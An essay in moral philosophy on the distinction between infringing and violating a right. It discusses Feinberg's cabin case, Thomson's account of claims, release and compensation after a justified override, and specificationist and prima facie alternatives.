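# Infringing and violating a right, and what is owed after a justified override

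## The cabin in the storm and the distinction it suggests

In moral philosophy, to infringe a right is to fail to give someone what they have a right to. To violate a right is to infringe it when one ought not to. Most speakers use the two verbs interchangeably, but philosophers distinguished them in the 1970s to describe cases in which a person permissibly acts against someone else's right and yet seems to owe the right-holder something afterwards.

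Some critics deny that such cases exist. They hold that a right which gives way in an emergency never covered the emergency, so the person in need infringed nothing. The dispute affects what people owe one another after an emergency, whether money, an explanation, or perhaps an apology. A similar dispute arises in the law of necessity, which allows a person to damage another's property to avert a greater harm.

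### Feinberg's cabin

The standard example comes from a lecture on euthanasia, Feinberg's (1977) *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A backpacker in high mountain country is caught in an unexpected blizzard that threatens her life. She finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter and clearly someone's private property. She smashes a window, climbs in and shelters there for three days until the storm dies down, eating the owner's food and burning his wooden furniture to keep warm.

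Feinberg holds that she is surely justified in doing all of this, but that she has still infringed "the clear rights of another person". As evidence of the infringement, he says that it would be natural for her to thank the owner and express regret for the damage, and that almost everyone would agree that she owes him compensation for the food, the window and the furniture.

The wording of the case rules out several easy answers. Nobody expected the blizzard, so the backpacker was not reckless to set off. The cabin is empty, so she cannot ask permission. It clearly belongs to someone, so she is not mistaken about whose it is. Later writers have changed the story to suit their purposes. In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, Spafford (2025) keeps only the broken window. In *Specifying Absolute Rights*, Shafer-Landau (1995) has the hiker knock first and makes the reader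 the cabin's owner, whereas Feinberg made the reader the intruder.

Feinberg used the cabin example in a lecture on euthanasia. He wanted to know whether people could keep their right to life in all circumstances even though killing is sometimes permissible. For that he needed an example of a right that stays in force while someone justifiably acts against it, and property rights were the least controversial one.

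### Claims and the duties that match them

The word "right" covers several different things, and the cabin case concerns only one of them. The usual starting point is a 1913 article by the law professor Wesley Hohfeld, which Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, adapted from law to morality. Following Hohfeld, she calls a right in the strictest sense a *claim*. A claim always has a matching duty on the other side. If A owns a piece of land and has a claim against B that B stay off it, then B has a duty toward A to stay off, and the two statements are equivalent. In general:

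X has a claim against Y that *p* if and only if Y has a duty toward X that Y discharges if and only if *p*.

A claim therefore holds between particular parties. A's claim that B keep off the land is against B, and gives A no claim against a third person that B keep off. The duty has a direction too, since B owes it to A. In *Perspectivism and Rights*, Bruno (2025) gives the example of someone who impermissibly reads another person's diary, and so wrongs the diary's owner as well as acting wrongly. *In Defense of Claim Rights* (Da Silva 2024) still defines claim-rights by their matching duties, so usage on this point has hardly changed in a century.

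In Hohfeld's scheme, a *privilege* is the absence of a duty. If C tells D to eat C's salad, D no longer has a duty to C to leave the salad alone, but C does not acquire a duty to make sure that D eats it.

In the 1977 lecture, Feinberg also uses "claim" in a looser sense, for a set of reasons that supports having a right but may not establish one. In what follows, "claim" always means the full right with its matching duty.

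### Infringing and violating

Thomson states the distinction in terms of claims. Suppose B owes it to A to stay off A's land, and B walks onto it. B has infringed A's claim, because A did not get what B owed. B has violated the claim only if B also ought not to have walked onto the land. Infringement requires no malice or carelessness. Someone who makes a promise and then, through no fault of her own, cannot keep it has still infringed a claim.

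Every violation is thus an infringement, but it is an open question whether every infringement is a violation. If it is, then all claims are "absolute" in Thomson's sense, which she denies. Feinberg, who took the distinction from an earlier lecture of hers, warns that "absolute" can also describe a right that its holder has in all possible circumstances. A right could be absolute in that sense even if people may sometimes permissibly infringe it.

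A burglar who forces the cabin window on a mild afternoon and carries off the furniture both infringes and violates the owner's claim. According to Feinberg, the hiker infringes the same claim without violating it. The definitions alone do not establish this, because someone who thinks the owner had no claim against a freezing stranger can accept both definitions and conclude that the hiker infringed nothing.

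### Waiver, forfeiture and excuse

If Feinberg is right, the hiker's break-in is a justified override, an infringement that is permissible because something more important was at stake. Three other situations look similar but work differently.

An owner who has told the hiker to use the cabin whenever she likes has *waived* his claim. Feinberg explains that to waive a claim is to release other people from their duties to oneself, as a landowner does by inviting a stranger onto his land. The visitor gains a privilege and infringes nothing by walking in. In the blizzard, nobody gave permission. Thomson argues that when people appeal to what someone would have agreed to, the justification comes from whatever makes the thing worth agreeing to, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. On that view, the break-in is permissible because the hiker's life is in danger, not because any decent owner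 would have allowed it. It seems permissible even if the owner is a miser who would have refused.

A person *forfeits* a claim by misconduct, whether or not he wants to lose it. Thomson imagines that B villainously sets out to blind A, and that A can save his sight only by killing B. A may kill B, but she argues that this cannot be an override. She assumes, as a first approximation, that one may infringe a claim only if infringing it does sufficiently more good than respecting it, and A's sight is not worth more to A than B's life is to B. So B must have lost his claim against being killed, at least while killing him is the only defence. The cabin's owner has attacked nobody, and so has not forfeited a claim in this way.

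Feinberg retells an example of Thomson's in which a murderous driver attacks someone using a tank with an innocent child tied to the front. The intended victim has nowhere to hide, so he fires an antitank gun, killing both the driver and the child. Feinberg thinks the survivor owes no compensation for killing the driver. But he thinks the survivor has a strong obligation to the child's parents to make things right somehow, because he infringed her right to life, though he did not violate it. Feinberg does not settle whether the driver lost a right he once had or never had one that covered this situation.

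*Excuse* is the easiest of the three to confuse with justification, because in both cases it would be unfair to blame the agent. The difference is that a justified act is permissible and an excused act is wrong. In an example that Spafford adapts from Tom Dougherty, an unforeseeable glitch sends an email from one person's account giving another person permission to do something. The recipient relies on the message and does it, which leaves the supposed sender considerably worse off. Spafford judges that the recipient acted impermissibly, because the supposed sender never consented, but that she is blameless, because her evidence was good and she was not negligent in trusting it. In a companion case, a woman whose identical twin is a killer at large walks up to a stranger for help after her car breaks down, and the stranger, reasonably taking her for the twin, knocks her unconscious.

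The email is an apparent waiver and the twin an apparent forfeiture. In *Rewriting Rights*, Jørgensen (2025) treats consenting and attacking as two ways people rewrite their own rights, and uses "normative opacity" for the situation of someone who cannot be sure whether another person has done so. The hiker in Feinberg's story has no such doubt, because she knows the cabin is someone else's and that she has no permission.

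### Justified on the facts, justified on the evidence

Whether Spafford's email reader acted wrongly depends on whether permissibility is determined by the facts or by what the agent had good reason to believe. Bruno illustrates the disagreement with an example set at a tea party, where Guest asks Host for a spoonful of sugar. Neither knows that someone has laced the sugar with an undetectable poison, which will kill Guest if Host spoons it in.

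Objectivists decide what Host ought to do by looking at all the relevant facts, known or unknown. On their view, Host ought not to give Guest the sugar, and she acts wrongly if she does, though her ignorance may fully excuse her. Perspectivists count only the facts accessible to the agent. They think Host ought to give Guest the sugar, because Guest asked for it and nothing Host could know gives her a strong enough reason to refuse.

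Feinberg's hiker is justified on both the facts and the evidence, since the blizzard is real and she can see it. In other versions of the story, the two standards give different results. Suppose every sign points to a deadly storm and she breaks in, but the storm then veers off and would never have touched her. Her act was justified on the evidence but not on the facts. If she instead breaks in on a whim, unaware of a coming storm that would have killed her outside, her act is justified only on the facts.

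Claims may follow a different standard from judgments about what a person ought to do. Bruno, who looks for a way to defend perspectivism about "ought", concedes that judgments about rights seem markedly more objective. In *Rights*, Bowen (2025) asks whether rights depend on the facts, on the best available evidence or on people's actual beliefs. He finds the facts-based answer the best supported of the three, though he admits that it faces a difficult problem.

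If that is correct, Host infringes Guest's claim not to be poisoned, however innocent she is. Whether she also violates it depends on which theory of "ought" is true, because Thomson uses that word to define a violation. On the perspectivist theory, Host's act is an infringement without a violation, like the hiker's, but it is not an override, because nothing more important than Guest's life was at stake and Host had no idea she was acting against a claim.

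Authors also use the verb "to wrong" differently. Thomson says that Y wronged X only if Y violated a claim of X's, and admits that this is stricter than ordinary speech. Spafford says that a person wrongs a claimholder whenever she fails to discharge the duty that matches the claim, and he applies the word even to blameless infringements such as the one the email produced. Taken literally, his formula means that the hiker wrongs the owner, while for Thomson she does not. Chapman (1991), in *Compensatory Justice*, summarises a chapter by Gerald Gaus that uses the word in a third way, separating infringements that are harms, which money can make good, from those that are wrongs, which show disrespect for a person and which no payment can put right. A sentence such as "she wronged him and owes him for it" can therefore be true in one author's usage and false in another's, even when they agree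 about the case.

### Four propositions that cannot all be true

Shafer-Landau reduces the cabin case to four statements, given here in slightly different words:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty to stay out unless the owner lets them in.
3. So nobody else may permissibly enter unless the owner lets them in.
4. But the hiker may permissibly enter although the owner has not let her in.

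Each of the four statements is plausible. The first seems simply to describe ownership, and the second follows from it by Hohfeld's pairing of claims with duties. The third seems to follow from the second because of what a duty is. The fourth is what nearly everyone concludes about the blizzard. But (3) and (4) contradict each other, so the four can't all be true.

Specificationists, including Shafer-Landau, reject (1) because they think the owner's right has an exception for emergencies like this one. Prima facie theorists reject (3) because they think the right in (1) and the duty in (2) are presumptions that something weightier can defeat. Infringement theorists such as Feinberg and Thomson also reject (3), but they hold that the owner's right and the hiker's duty remain fully real during the storm. Rejecting (4) would mean saying that the hiker should freeze on the doorstep. Shafer-Landau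 treats that as a last resort, and he reads even the libertarian Robert Nozick as allowing exceptions to property rights in cases of moral catastrophe.

Shafer-Landau describes the infringement theorists differently. He complains that they have never said whether they reject (2) or (3), and argues that they must reject (2), because having a full duty not to do something means that doing it is forbidden. The complaint seems unfair. Feinberg had accepted in 1977 that, on this view, a person may sometimes justifiably fail to discharge a duty. Thomson keeps the equivalence between claims and duties but denies that B's duty toward A to stay off the land entails that B ought to stay off. *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number* (Kiesewetter 2023) calls the general position "rights contributionism", the view that a claim-right contributes to the verdict on what someone ought to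 do but does not by itself settle it.

Thomson and Shafer-Landau disagree partly about the word "duty", and Thomson could accept his use of it without giving up her view. She would still hold that the hiker is under some constraint toward the owner, which persists through the storm even though it does not settle what the hiker ought to do. She would then have to explain what that constraint consists in and why anyone should believe it exists.

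## Why an overridden claim may still be a claim

Thomson finds evidence for this constraint in what an infringer owes the rights-holder before and after the infringement. If there is time, the infringer has to ask for a release. If there is no time, or the rights-holder refuses, the infringer has to compensate the rights-holder for at least part of the loss. She argues that the simplest explanation of both duties is that the rights-holder had a claim, even though the infringer acted permissibly.

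Her opponent holds that all claims are absolute, meaning that if A has a claim that B do something, then B ought to do it. She grants that this thesis is attractive because it makes the connection between claims and "ought" as simple as possible and fits the way people talk. Someone who says "I have a right that you do this" usually seems to think that nothing more needs saying. She uses "ought" strictly, for what morality requires, and on this usage nobody ought to do each of two things when doing both is impossible.

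### Two contracts for a hundred widgets

A manufacturer contracts to supply company C with 100 widgets next Friday. He then contracts to supply company D with another 100 that Friday. This morning he learns that, through no fault of his own, he will have only 100 widgets by Friday because his regular supplier cannot deliver the materials. C will lose $1,000 if its widgets do not arrive, and D will lose $800.

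If both contracts created claims and all claims are absolute, then the supplier ought to deliver 100 widgets to C and 100 to D, which is impossible. A defender of absolute claims could reply that only one contract created a claim, presumably the one with C, because it came first and C has more to lose. This is more plausible than replying that promises and contracts never create claims, because then it would be strange for anyone to rely on them.

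Thomson thinks this cannot account for what the manufacturer has to do next. He has to warn both companies, so that they can limit their losses, and try to buy a release from one of them. Although he is blameless, neither company has to release him for free. D could reasonably ask for about $800, which would leave it as well off as if the widgets had arrived, and C could ask for about $1,000. It is cheaper to pay D and deliver to C, though Thomson sees nothing wrong with his paying C the extra $200 instead if he has his own reasons. But if D never had a claim, D has nothing to release him from, and he would get nothing in return for the $800.

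Now suppose there is no time to negotiate. The manufacturer delivers to C, and D loses $800. Although the manufacturer has done the best he could, he still has to absorb at least part of D's loss. Thomson does not say how much.

D's position differs from that of a tenant in an example she takes from the legal scholar Charles Fried. The tenant rents a flat because his neighbour and her friends regularly play chamber music next door. If they stop, he too loses something he was counting on. But they never invited him to count on it, so they have not taken on a promisor's responsibility.

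Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Someone who is about to break a promise must, other things being equal, ask for a release if there is time.
2. Someone who breaks a promise without a release must, other things being equal, compensate the promisee for at least part of any loss.
3. Both duties can hold when breaking the promise is permissible and the promisor is not at fault.
4. The simplest explanation is that the promisee has a claim to the promised thing, even when it is false that the promisor ought to provide it.
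5. So not all claims are absolute.

The phrase "other things being equal" allows for many exceptions. There is no point in asking an unconscious person for a release. If a student stakes his house and car on a professor's being in her office at four o'clock, she does not have to cover his loss when she fails to turn up. Thomson calls compensating "an act like any other", meaning that many considerations bear on whether someone has to do it. Her argument therefore requires only that, in ordinary cases, an unmet claim makes a difference that would be hard to explain without the claim, even if compensation is not owed after every infringement.

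### The parent and the neighbour's land

The manufacturer's promise invited D to rely on getting the widgets, and D planned around them. A critic might argue that this reliance alone explains why the manufacturer owes D some protection against loss, so there is no need to add that D had a claim to the widgets. Thomson's next example is harder to explain this way because it involves no promise.

Suppose B's child falls seriously ill, and by far the shortest way to the hospital crosses a corner of A's land. A has not given B permission to enter, but B may plainly take the child that way. If the corner is part of a meadow and the crossing does no harm, she thinks B may cross without the slightest concern, though he would do well to tell A afterwards. If the crossing will badly damage plantings central to A's livelihood, B ought to ask first if there is time, and otherwise ought to compensate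 A for at least some of the damage. The child's need makes the crossing permissible, but it does not by itself make it right for A to bear the whole cost.

B never invited A to rely on anything. A's standing comes from owning the land, and as Thomson points out, people buy land partly to have claims that others stay off it. A surviving claim can explain B's duties to A in the same way it explains the manufacturer's duties to D.

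The harmless crossing fits less well, because B has no damage to repair and apparently no need to worry about permission, so neither of the two marks of a claim is present. A plausibly has the same claim in both versions of the story, with only the damage differing, but then all the evidence for the claim comes from the version with the plantings.

Some philosophers also reject Thomson's judgment about what the infringer owes. Philippa Foot, imagining that she misses an appointment to help an accident victim, wrote that she would be sorry but would not have to make restitution. Thomson finds this "remarkably cavalier", because it lets a rescuer charge the full cost of her altruism to someone else, though she suspects that Foot had in mind missed appointments that cause only inconvenience. Thomson softens her own verdict when the infringer acts for a stranger. If the sick child is C's and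 not B's, B still has to pay something, but A may have to share the cost.

### The Simplifying Idea

Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus had already drawn a different conclusion from the aftermath of a broken promise. Suppose a man promises a banana to C and another to D, finds only one, and rightly gives it to C. It then seems fitting for him to feel remorse and make amends to D. On their view, this indicates that he ought to have given D a banana too, although he could not have given one to both.

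Thomson finds that conclusion odd. If someone asks what to do with his only banana, it doesn't help to tell him that he ought to give it to C and ought to give it to D. She traces the mistake to what she calls the *Simplifying Idea*, the view that a moral consideration can have force only by entailing that somebody ought to do something.

Williams and Marcus conclude from the amends due to D that there was a second "ought". Defenders of absolute claims also accept the Simplifying Idea, but they hold that a second "ought" is impossible and so conclude that D had no claim. Without the Simplifying Idea, neither conclusion follows. The promise gave D a claim and the man did not meet it, which is enough to explain why he has to make amends, whether or not he ought to have given D the banana.

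She offers no independent refutation of the Simplifying Idea, saying only that it is far from obvious and makes too much of morality hard to explain. But she does give an example of an "ought" without a claim. Alfred's pencil breaks during a lecture, and Bert, sitting beside him, has plenty. Bert ought to lend him one, but Alfred has no claim that he do so. If this is possible, it is less surprising that a claim can exist without an "ought".

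### Whether the landowner may stop the parent

Another argument for absolute claims assumes that people may protect their rights. If A has a claim that B stay off his land, then surely A may keep B off. If A may keep B off, B ought not to enter. Together these premises imply that every claim is absolute. They also imply that A has no claim in the case of the sick child, because it would be appalling for A to stop B from crossing.

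Thomson denies that people may always enforce their claims. Suppose a manufacturer has only one contract and can easily fulfil it, but would rather spend Friday at the beach. Even a defender of absolute claims will agree that the buyer has a claim and that the manufacturer ought to deliver. The buyer may threaten to sue, but may not shoot the manufacturer in the foot, even if nothing else would make him deliver. The buyer still has the claim, and has to look for a remedy afterwards.

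Sometimes a normally harmless way of defending a claim would have terrible results. Suppose a man with a sledgehammer is about to smash the plastic flamingo on a householder's lawn. She could stop him with a fierce shout, but the shout would startle Jones, who is balanced on the edge of a nearby cliff, and he would fall. She ought to keep quiet, but she still has her claim that the man leave the flamingo alone. The landowner's position is similar, because locking a gate is normally harmless but here would lead to the child's death.

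One could amend the principle to say that people may enforce their claims whenever they can do so permissibly. Thomson replies that this is trivial, because anyone may bring about a result by permissible means, with or without a claim. The first person to reach a favourite spot on a public beach permissibly keeps others out of it, despite having no claim that they stay away. She accepts the weaker view that a person about to infringe a claim usually forfeits some of his own claims against interference.

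These examples rebut an argument against A's having a claim, but they give no reason to think he has one. The man with the sledgehammer acts wrongly and the parent does not, so the flamingo story is not an example of a permissible infringement. It shows only that A could have a claim he may not enforce.

### When infringing a claim is permissible

If a claim does not settle what other people ought to do, it must bear on the question in some other way. Thomson starts from the *Tradeoff Idea*, the rough rule she applied to the villain who sets out to blind A. Under this rule, an infringement is permissible exactly when it would do sufficiently more good than respecting the claim would. The rule differs from utilitarianism because a slight gain is not enough, and a sufficient gain makes the infringement permissible without making it obligatory.

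She then amends the idea several times. By "good" she means good for particular people, in fact and not just in their opinion. She also singles out the person whose claim is at stake, requiring that the gain to those who benefit be sufficiently greater than that person's loss.

How much greater depends on the claim's *stringency*, which she measures by how bad the infringement would be for the rights-holder. One may kick A in the shin, causing brief pain and a bruise, to save four lives, but a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man and transplant his organs into five dying patients, although this would also save a net four lives. If someone has a disease that makes a kick in the shin fatal, his claim against the kick is at least as stringent as his claim against being killed.

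Soriano defends this account in *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, but she describes Feinberg's cabin as a conflict between the owner's right to property and the hiker's right to life, which the theory resolves by reducing the stringency of the owner's right. On Thomson's own principles, the storm does not reduce that stringency, because a broken window is as bad for the owner in a blizzard as on a fine day. Only the hiker's potential gain has grown. The hiker has an urgent need, but no competing claim to be saved. If dying people had such claims, a patient's claim to a kidney would be more stringent than a healthy person's claim to keep his second one, since dying is worse than losing a kidney. Surgeons could then take kidneys by force.

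The infringer's circumstances also matter. If a driver's brakes fail and he can only choose between killing Lewis and killing Michael, he may toss a coin, although neither choice does more good than the other. In another case, villains will kill five people unless someone kicks A, but A is standing next to B at the edge of a cliff, and the kick would knock B over. The kick would still save a net four lives, but it is now impermissible because it would kill B. And if the infringer could achieve the same good without infringing any claim, for instance by getting a release, he may not infringe even a weak one. Thomson sets these complications aside by applying the Tradeoff Idea to situations in which no third party has a relevant claim and there is no innocent way to produce the same good.

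Thomson also restricts how the good may be distributed. According to her *High-Threshold Thesis*, at least one person's gain must be large enough by itself to justify the infringement. Small gains to many people do not add up, so nobody may kill one person to spare billions a minor headache. A harsher consequence is that if it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, it is wrong to kill one to save any number. Thomson accepts this, but she knows that many people will not, and she does not rely on it in later arguments.

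Her last amendment counts *advantages* as well as actual benefits, because a kick to A that will very probably save B's life seems permissible even if B dies anyway. The size of an advantage is the increase in the probability of a benefit multiplied by how good the benefit would be.

The case of the sick child can test the amended idea. Suppose that, on some scale of how good or bad things are for people, losing the plantings makes A worse off by 10 and surviving makes the child better off by 1,000. The amended idea includes no such scale and no figure for "sufficiently", so suppose also that a claim this stringent gives way only to a gain of 100 or more. The table compares four reasons for driving across the land.

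| What the crossing would achieve | Largest gain to one person | Total gain | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's chance of survival rises from 50% to 90% | 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 | 400 | Yes |
| The same, but a public road would give the child an 89.9% chance | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 1 | No |
| 10,000 commuters save a few minutes each | 0.1 | 1,000 | No |
| Medicine reaches 1,000 patients sooner, and each one's chance of survival rises by half a percentage point | 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 | 5,000 | No |

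The first three verdicts seem right, but the last does not. Delivering the medicine would save five lives on average and crossing with the child would save 0.4, yet only the child's crossing passes the test. This result comes from combining the High-Threshold Thesis with advantages, since no single patient gains more than 5. Thomson's closing statement of her view allows an infringer to appeal either to an advantage or to an actual benefit. If five patients do survive because of the delivery, each gains 1,000, and the crossing was permissible. But then its permissibility depends on how things turn out, and she had introduced advantages to avoid that. People who let large numbers count can approve the delivery more easily, though they need another way to rule out the commuters.

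### How much the simplest explanation proves

Oberdiek (2004), in *Lost in Moral Space*, set out to rebut Thomson's case for distinguishing infringements from violations. Spafford objects that infringement theorists presuppose a duty to compensate, which he thinks they should give up. If he is right, she loses half of her evidence. She also argues from the duty to seek a release, and that duty could exist even if an infringer owed nothing afterwards. (Whether owing compensation is a sign of infringement at all is a separate dispute.)

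Kiesewetter gives a broader version of the argument that does not depend on compensation. Alan has promised to help Belma move house, but his child falls ill and he has to stay at home. If Belma hears of this, she can still release him from the promise. If the illness had already cancelled it, she would have nothing left to release him from. In a variation, Alan has stronger reason to see an old friend who is in town for one day than to help Belma. He then learns that an equally important friend will be at Belma's move. The two friendships now offset each other, so the promise should tip the balance in favour of helping her, which it could not do if it had already lost all its force.

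A defender of absolute claims might answer that the second friend changes the circumstances, so Belma's lapsed claim returns. But to know when her claim lapses and returns, he has to weigh the promise against the value of seeing a friend, which already treats the promise as having weight while it is overridden. Thomson similarly complains that her opponents work out what someone ought to do in order to discover what claims people have, when the claims should help determine what that person ought to do.

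The two views are closer in simplicity than her argument implies, so simplicity alone will not decide between them. She can explain release and compensation in a sentence, but she needs three chapters to connect claims with what people ought to do, and the principle she ends with applies only after she has set aside third parties and alternatives. The defender of absolute claims can make that connection in a sentence but has to work hard to explain release and compensation.

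The disagreement is also partly verbal. Thomson invites readers who prefer the term "prima facie rights" to pencil "pf" in front of "rights" wherever she uses it. Kiesewetter likewise thinks that someone who accepts overridable "claims" but reserves the word "right" for undefeated ones has conceded the substantive point.

The examples support the view that D and the landowner keep something through the emergency that the disappointed tenant never had, and that it entitles them to grant a release or ask a price for one. It is harder to show that they keep a claim to the widgets or to an empty field. They might have a claim to a package, such as widgets or else a fair payment. Thomson replies that this gives the payment too much weight, because a manufacturer who simply preferred to go to the beach could then pay D, and D would have received everything it had a claim to. That reply relies on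 the judgment that the manufacturer ought to deliver the widgets, not on an appeal to simplicity.

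## Rights with built-in exceptions

Someone who thinks that all claims are absolute can still accept that people own cabins and that promises are binding. She can say that the claims of owners and promisees cover less than the usual wording suggests. On this view, called *specificationism*, the cabin owner's claim has an exception for deadly blizzards. The view's name comes from the idea that a complete statement of a right would specify its exceptions.

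### Two places for an exception

Thomson describes two ways of adding an exception, using promises as her example. On what she calls the *External-Condition Reply*, a promise gives the promisee a claim only if the promisor ought to keep it. If it turns out that he may break the promise, the promisee never had a claim. On the *Internal-Condition Reply*, every promise creates a claim, but the condition is part of what the promisee has a claim to. For the cabin, the two replies come out like this:

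- External: the owner has a claim that the hiker stay out, if and only if she ought to stay out.
- Internal: the owner has a claim that the hiker stay-out-if-and-only-if-she-ought-to-stay-out.

On the external version, the owner has no claim against the hiker during the storm, whereas on the internal version he has the same claim whatever the weather. The hiker satisfies that claim when she breaks in, because she does not stay out and it is false that she ought to stay out.

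Taken literally, Thomson's wording of the internal version implies that the hiker can infringe the owner's claim by leaving his cabin alone. Thomson does not mention this absurd consequence. Suppose the hiker may break in but stays out because of her scruples. She stays out although it is false that she ought to, so the "if and only if" fails and she infringes the claim. A specificationist can avoid this by dropping half of the condition, so that the owner has a claim only that if the hiker ought to stay out, she does. The table uses the repaired version.

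| What the hiker does | Exception as a condition on having the claim | Exception inside the claim | Infringement theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in on a mild afternoon | Infringes and violates the claim | Infringes and violates the claim | Infringes and violates the claim |
| Breaks in during the storm | There is no claim to infringe | Meets the claim | Infringes the claim without violating it |
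| Stays outside during the storm | There is no claim to meet | Meets the claim | Meets the claim |

In both versions, "she ought to stay out" abbreviates a long list of facts, such as whether anyone's life is in danger and whether other shelter is nearby. Thomson uses the abbreviation because nobody has the list. Shafer-Landau defends the version with the list and puts the exceptions inside the right. On his view, people have a right not to be killed except in circumstances A, B, C and so on, rather than a right to life as such.

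### Why someone might want the exceptions

Free speech supports specificationism better than property does. The Canadian Charter guarantees its rights subject to reasonable limits that a free and democratic society can justify. The US Bill of Rights has no such clause, but the Supreme Court still reads the First Amendment as leaving child pornography and incitement to imminent violence unprotected. Oberdiek (2010), in *Specifying Constitutional Rights*, suggests that a limitation clause only makes explicit what is already implicit whenever people invoke a right. It is more natural to say that someone who sells child pornography never had a right to do so than to say that he has a right which the state justifiably infringes.

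Oberdiek extends this to moral rights in general. The right to free expression may protect one kind of speech but not another, or the same speech on one occasion but not the next. He thinks it is indeterminate whether the right covers the speech until someone has considered everything that bears on whether the speech is justifiable.

Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, finds this way of thinking about rights in John Stuart Mill, for whom a person has a right to something if society ought to protect him in possessing it. He also finds it in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that even in most hard cases one of the litigants already has a right to win, and the judge has to work out which. On both accounts, a right cannot be outweighed. Brink calls rights that cannot be outweighed *resultant*, because they are the result of weighing everything relevant. He contrasts them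 with *contributory* rights, which go into the weighing and may be outweighed. Brink thinks that people need both notions, whereas specificationists believe only in resultant rights.

Shafer-Landau's own case for absolute rights is that rights protect people, and it makes no sense to call something a protection if others have no duty to respect it. He adds that absoluteness gives rights a special place in morality, because ideals and virtues, unlike rights, can give way to other considerations. He does not conclude that rights are all that matters, since someone who insists on his rights can still be stingy or malicious.

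The example of free speech is weaker evidence than it looks, because infringement theorists also accept that claims have limits. They agree, for example, that an attacker can forfeit a claim. Brink, who thinks contributory rights can be overridden, notes that only free and voluntary promises bind, so a promise made at gunpoint creates nothing to override. The dispute is about whether a stranger's emergency limits the owner's claim the way coercion limits promising, and the pornographer's case doesn't help settle it.

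### Prima facie rights

Phillip Montague defends another alternative to infringement theory in *When Rights Are Permissibly Infringed* (1988). He thinks the owner has a *prima facie right* to keep strangers out, which amounts to a full right only if nothing weightier defeats it. The storm defeats it, so the hiker infringes no full right. But the prima facie right can still explain why there was something morally bad about breaking in.

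Thomson offers a reconstruction of how philosophers came to need the term. They began by assuming that all rights are absolute. They then noticed that a promise makes some moral difference even if the promisor turns out to be free to break it, and that English has no short name for this difference. So they said that the promise gives X a prima facie right against Y that Y do something, meaning that:

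1. other things being equal, Y ought to do it; and
2. X's right is a full one whenever Y really ought to keep the promise.

Clause 2, combined with the assumption that rights are absolute, amounts to the External-Condition Reply. Clause 1 describes what X still has when the condition fails.

Thomson thinks the notion of a prima facie right is idle because only people who assume that all rights are absolute need it. Anyone who gives up that assumption can say that X has a right, and then ask how it bears on what Y ought to do. Calling the right prima facie does not help answer that question, because someone would still have to say which prima facie rights people have and how these support conclusions about what to do. She also doubts that people who use the term had considered the need to ask for a release, though they could add this to the definition.

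Shafer-Landau rejects prima facie rights for a different reason. He says that rights either explain moral verdicts or record them. If they explain verdicts, prima facie rights explain very little, since nothing follows from one until somebody weighs it against everything else, and nobody has a plausible procedure for weighing it. A fixed ranking would not suit considerations whose importance varies from case to case, and choosing whatever produces the most good would turn the theory into consequentialism. If rights merely record verdicts, they include only undefeated rights, so prima facie rights have no use.

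The complaint about weighing applies equally to Shafer-Landau. Earlier in the same article, he says working out a right's exceptions is the same problem as balancing prima facie rights, or knowing when someone may infringe a full right. If nobody has a procedure for balancing, nobody has one for writing the exceptions either. He draws the parallel to defend specificationism, but it removes his main objection to Montague.

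Kiesewetter warns against confusing prima facie rights with *pro tanto* rights. Strictly speaking, a prima facie right is a sign that someone has a right, and the sign can mislead. A pro tanto right is a full right that other considerations can outweigh. Infringement theorists see the owner's claim as a right of this second kind.

### A list that nobody can finish

Feinberg objected that nobody had ever written out even one right with all its exceptions, and that specificationism would leave people badly ignorant of their own rights. In Brink's sketch, a full statement of the right to free speech would have to deal with incendiary speech, libel, fighting words, captive audiences, workplace harassment and hate speech, as well as rules about the time, place and manner of speaking. Even that list would be only a start, because a right qualified enough to prevail in one dispute may not prevail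 in the next, and would then need another clause. Brink thinks the full statement would be too esoteric to be of much use in political debate or education.

Shafer-Landau replies that the list might be possible even though nobody has written it. Even if it is impossible, he says, no critic has shown that a right can exist only if someone could know all of its content. People can also know most of what a right contains without knowing the rest. For example, they can be confident that the cabin owner's right has an exception for a dying hiker but unsure whether it has one for a hiker who is merely cold and miserable.

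He also considers whether morality might be too irregular for any finite list. *Particularists* believe that a feature that counts against one act may count differently, or not at all, in another case. If they are right, Shafer-Landau would give up general rights with exceptions in favor of indefinitely many specific rights, each held by a named person to a certain thing at a certain time in finely described circumstances. He counts this as an advantage of specificationism, because he thinks the other two theories need general rights and would be false if particularism were true. Kiesewetter finds it hard to see why. A particularist could say that this owner has a claim on this night and that the storm outweighs it.

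Some of the ignorance that troubled Feinberg arises under all three theories. A hiker who does not know how bad a storm must be before she may break in will not find out by changing her theory of rights. She can say she is unsure what the owner's right contains, whether the storm defeats it, or whether she may infringe it, but in each case she is equally unsure what to do.

But specificationism also makes it harder to know what rights people have. An infringement theorist can tell the owner exactly what claim he has without knowing when it would be overridden, but on Shafer-Landau's theory, the owner cannot know the full extent of his right without knowing every emergency that would limit it. Shafer-Landau accepts that, on his view, people are more often mistaken about who has which rights.

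### What a specified right can explain

A specificationist can say that the hiker may break in because the owner has no right to keep her out. But the only explanation for why the owner has no such right seems to be that the hiker may break in. Thomson raised this objection in the 1970s about the right to life. If people have to work out when killing is permissible before they can say what the right to life contains, they cannot use the right to explain why a particular killing is permissible. She later extended the objection to the External-Condition and Internal-Condition Replies, saying they "put the cart before the horse".

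Shafer-Landau answers that a specificationist need not wait for each verdict and then trim the right to fit. He could propose a right with a few general exceptions and apply it to new cases, for instance:

1. The owner of a building has a right that others stay out, unless someone has to enter to save a life.
2. The hiker has to enter the cabin to save her life.
3. So her entry infringes no right of the owner's.

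Moral principles usually explain in this way, by combining with the facts to yield a conclusion. An unexpected case may force the specificationist to revise premise 1, but moral philosophers of every kind revise principles that conflict with their firm judgments about cases.

He adds that the objection, if it worked, would count against every theory. Unless rights are self-evident, people must argue for them by weighing competing considerations. If this deprives specified rights of their power to explain, it does the same to prima facie rights and to rights that people may permissibly infringe.

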